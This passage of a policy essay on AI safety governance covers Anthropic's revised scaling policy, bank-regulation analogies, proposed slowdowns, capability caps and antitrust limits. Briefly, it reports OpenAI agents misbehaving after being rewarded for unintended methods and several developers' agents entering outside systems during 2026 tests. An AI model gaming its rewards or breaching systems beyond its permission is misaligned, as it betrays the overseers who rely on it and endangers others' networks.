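The company's main reason is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If a careful company paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research.

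In its announcement, Anthropic adds that three things had not gone as it had hoped. Its tests often left it unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, which gave it a weak case for asking others to act. Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. And one company might be unable to achieve some future safeguards alone. RAND had concluded that protection against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

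Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives a more personal defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years its models would cross thresholds that people understood to require protection against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models severely enough to have a similar effect. A pause might have been worthwhile if it had persuaded governments to act, but he expected people to see it as a false alarm. Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards against weapons development in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low, but nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

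GovAI also mentions that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have committed the company to very expensive safeguards or a pause.

If one of the six developers pauses, the joint chance falls from 5.9% to 4.9%. But if its absence made each of the other five about 20% more dangerous, raising their individual chances from 1% to 1.2%, the total would return to 5.9%. Pausing alone would therefore make the world less safe only if the careful company's absence raised its rivals' risk by more than that. Its presence might lower their risk through safety research that they copy or through its influence on legislation. It might also raise their risk, since one more strong competitor gives the others a reason to hurry. Anthropic's argument is plausible, but it depends on an effect whose size nobody knows.

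### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Mowshowitz adds that the policy sets no fixed rules for releasing a model and instead asks for a "strong argument", whose strength Anthropic itself judges, so the policy depends on trust. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

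Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But he accepts that it was easy to believe the company had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. Earlier, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* had raised the question of what a commitment means if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. A spokesperson answered that changes had to go through a defined process, including board approval. Version 3.0 went through that process, which shows that the process controls how Anthropic changes a promise but does little to protect the people relying on that promise.

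GovAI's researchers were "rather negative" at first but became more positive. They thought the collective problem was real, had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and preferred an honest policy to a promise that the company would not keep. They also valued the new risk reports. They worried most that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would weaken their own promises without adding transparency. They noted that by its own logic Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation, and that it could have made more promises that did not depend on what rivals did, such as minimum spending on safety.

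Nine months later, Anthropic voluntarily postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. Freedom Bunker reports that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. A company can evidently slow down without a binding promise, but rivals and the public could not have counted on it doing so. A six-week delay is also weak evidence that Anthropic would accept one of six months.

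### What bank regulators learned

Banking regulators faced a version of this problem before the 2008 financial crisis. They mostly asked whether each bank had enough capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, to cover its own risks. This could make one bank safer while endangering the others.

Suppose a bank has $100 billion in assets and $92 billion in debts, which leaves $8 billion in capital, and a rule requires capital of at least 8% of assets. The assets lose 2% of their value. The bank now has $98 billion in assets and $6 billion in capital, or about 6%. To get back to 8%, it can sell $23 billion of assets and repay debts with the money:

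6 ÷ (98 − 23) = 0.08

When a fall in bond prices reduces a bank's capital, selling some of its bonds is prudent for that bank. But if ten banks hold the same kind of bonds and all sell at once, the price falls again, every bank loses more capital, and they all have to sell more. In 2008, forced sales and falling prices reinforced each other in this way, and banks that had met their capital requirements had to be rescued.

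Regulators then added supervision of the whole system. The United States set up the Financial Stability Oversight Council, the European Union the European Systemic Risk Board, and Britain the Financial Policy Committee at the Bank of England. New international rules required extra capital from the banks whose failure would do the most damage to others. They also introduced a capital buffer that regulators can raise in good years and reduce in bad ones, so that banks do not all have to sell assets or stop lending at the same time. The Bank of England cut the British buffer from 1% to zero in March 2020, as the pandemic began. Regulators also run stress tests that examine how all the large banks would fare in the same hypothetical crisis.

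An AI regulator could borrow several of these methods. It could ask each developer what would happen if one technique defeated every developer's filters in the same week. It could require stronger safeguards for a model that thousands of other companies depend on, as banking regulators do for the largest banks. It could also tighten every company's limits as more companies approached a dangerous capability, because each company's share of the total acceptable risk would shrink.

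The comparison with banking has limits. Bank supervisors can measure capital in money, while estimates of AI risk can differ by a factor of ten. A central bank can lend to a bank in trouble, but no institution can offer a similar rescue after a pathogen is released. The new bank supervision has also not always worked. Credit Suisse was subject to the stricter rules for important banks and met its capital requirements, yet it needed a rescue in 2023.

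Somebody probably has to assess the risks from all the companies together. The EU's AI Office comes closest to being able to do this, since signatories of the Code of Practice must send it nearly unredacted reports on their models. It could compare their assumptions and look for shared weaknesses. But Meta and the leading Chinese developers have not signed, so any estimate of total risk it calculated would be too low.

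### Amodei's speed limit

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a joint slowdown on 12 September 2026. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes the plan. Each company would first give outside evaluators employee-like access. Companies in democracies would next agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then seek agreements with other countries. Amodei argued that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed. President Trump disagreed and called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

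On 30 November, Amodei outlined a law that would give government a larger role in this. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists its main parts. Developers would have to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, give evaluators access, and meet safety thresholds before going further. The government could block unsafe models. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop its successor, and an agency could extend the wait.

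Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Suppose each model helps to build the next, and training takes 30 days. Without a wait, a company could produce 12 generations a year. With Anthropic's present internal wait of 14 days, it could produce eight, and with a 90-day wait, three. However short training became, a 90-day wait would allow no more than about four. An inspector could check this limit using only dates, which would not be enough to check an estimate of catastrophic risk. But the wait does not limit how much more capable each generation is than the one before.

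Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that everything in the proposal depends on the officials who could stop a model, and that rules written with the largest companies would protect them from competition. Representative Greg Casar, by contrast, thinks a slower pace is not enough, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed banning AI that is too powerful for people to control.

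### OpenAI's capability limits and the problem of measurement

On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a limit on capability. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that developers would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and would raise that limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. Unlike a waiting period, this would restrict the size of each increase in capability, but it requires a measure of ability that every company accepts.

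Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower numbers meaning better prediction. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of eight. The measure is attractive because a developer can calculate it from a sample of text without designing tests of dangerous abilities.

Kaplan replied on 4 December in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's figures and offered to cooperate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Limiting it would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning. A company could then keep its text prediction just within the limit while its agents became much better at hacking. This objection is serious because OpenAI had traced part of its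 agents' misbehaviour to rewards for unintended methods, so a shared limit on perplexity could encourage the kind of training that had already caused problems.

### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security already has signatories, but it asks for much less. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, they promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines and no common limit on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

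The alerts may still be useful. Several developers' agents entered outside systems during tests in 2026, and an early warning from one company could have led the others to check their own networks.

| Proposal | What developers would do | Who would set the limit | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's outline for a law | Assess risks, admit evaluators and wait before using a new model to build the next | Congress, with an agency able to extend the wait | The government |
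| Altman and Brockman's capability limits | Stay below an agreed level until safeguards are adequate | The developers together | Each developer, by keeping to the agreement |
| Paris Call | Allow outside testing "where appropriate" and share alerts | Nobody | Nobody |
| Casar and Sanders' bill | Not build superintelligent AI | Congress | The government |

None of these measures would make anyone responsible for adding up the risk. A speed limit or a capability cap would probably lower the total, but a regulator would still not know whether it had fallen from 6% a year to 5% or to 0.5%.

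### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

In most industries, an agreement between competitors to delay their products would harm customers, and antitrust law exists to prevent such agreements. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement, as the Associated Press reported.

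Good intentions may not be a sufficient defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, whereas Altman has said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Lawyers have begun to advise companies on these risks, as Seul, Kully and Serafino do in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (2026).

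The legal risk depends on what the companies do. Anthropic can delay its own model without asking anyone. Sharing incident alerts or test methods is much less likely to restrict competition than agreeing on release dates or limits on product capabilities. US law also generally protects companies that lobby together for legislation. If Congress requires a 90-day wait, a company that complies has not conspired with its rivals. The proposals that would do most to limit the total risk therefore have the greatest need for government involvement.

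A national law would still not cover foreign developers. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers did not wait and their progress did not depend on American models, two 90-day waits would use up a six-month lead. Amodei therefore combines the slowdown with restrictions on chip exports and stronger protection against theft, to preserve the lead while American companies wait. But the restrictions also give China less reason to trust the countries that would later ask it to accept a common limit.
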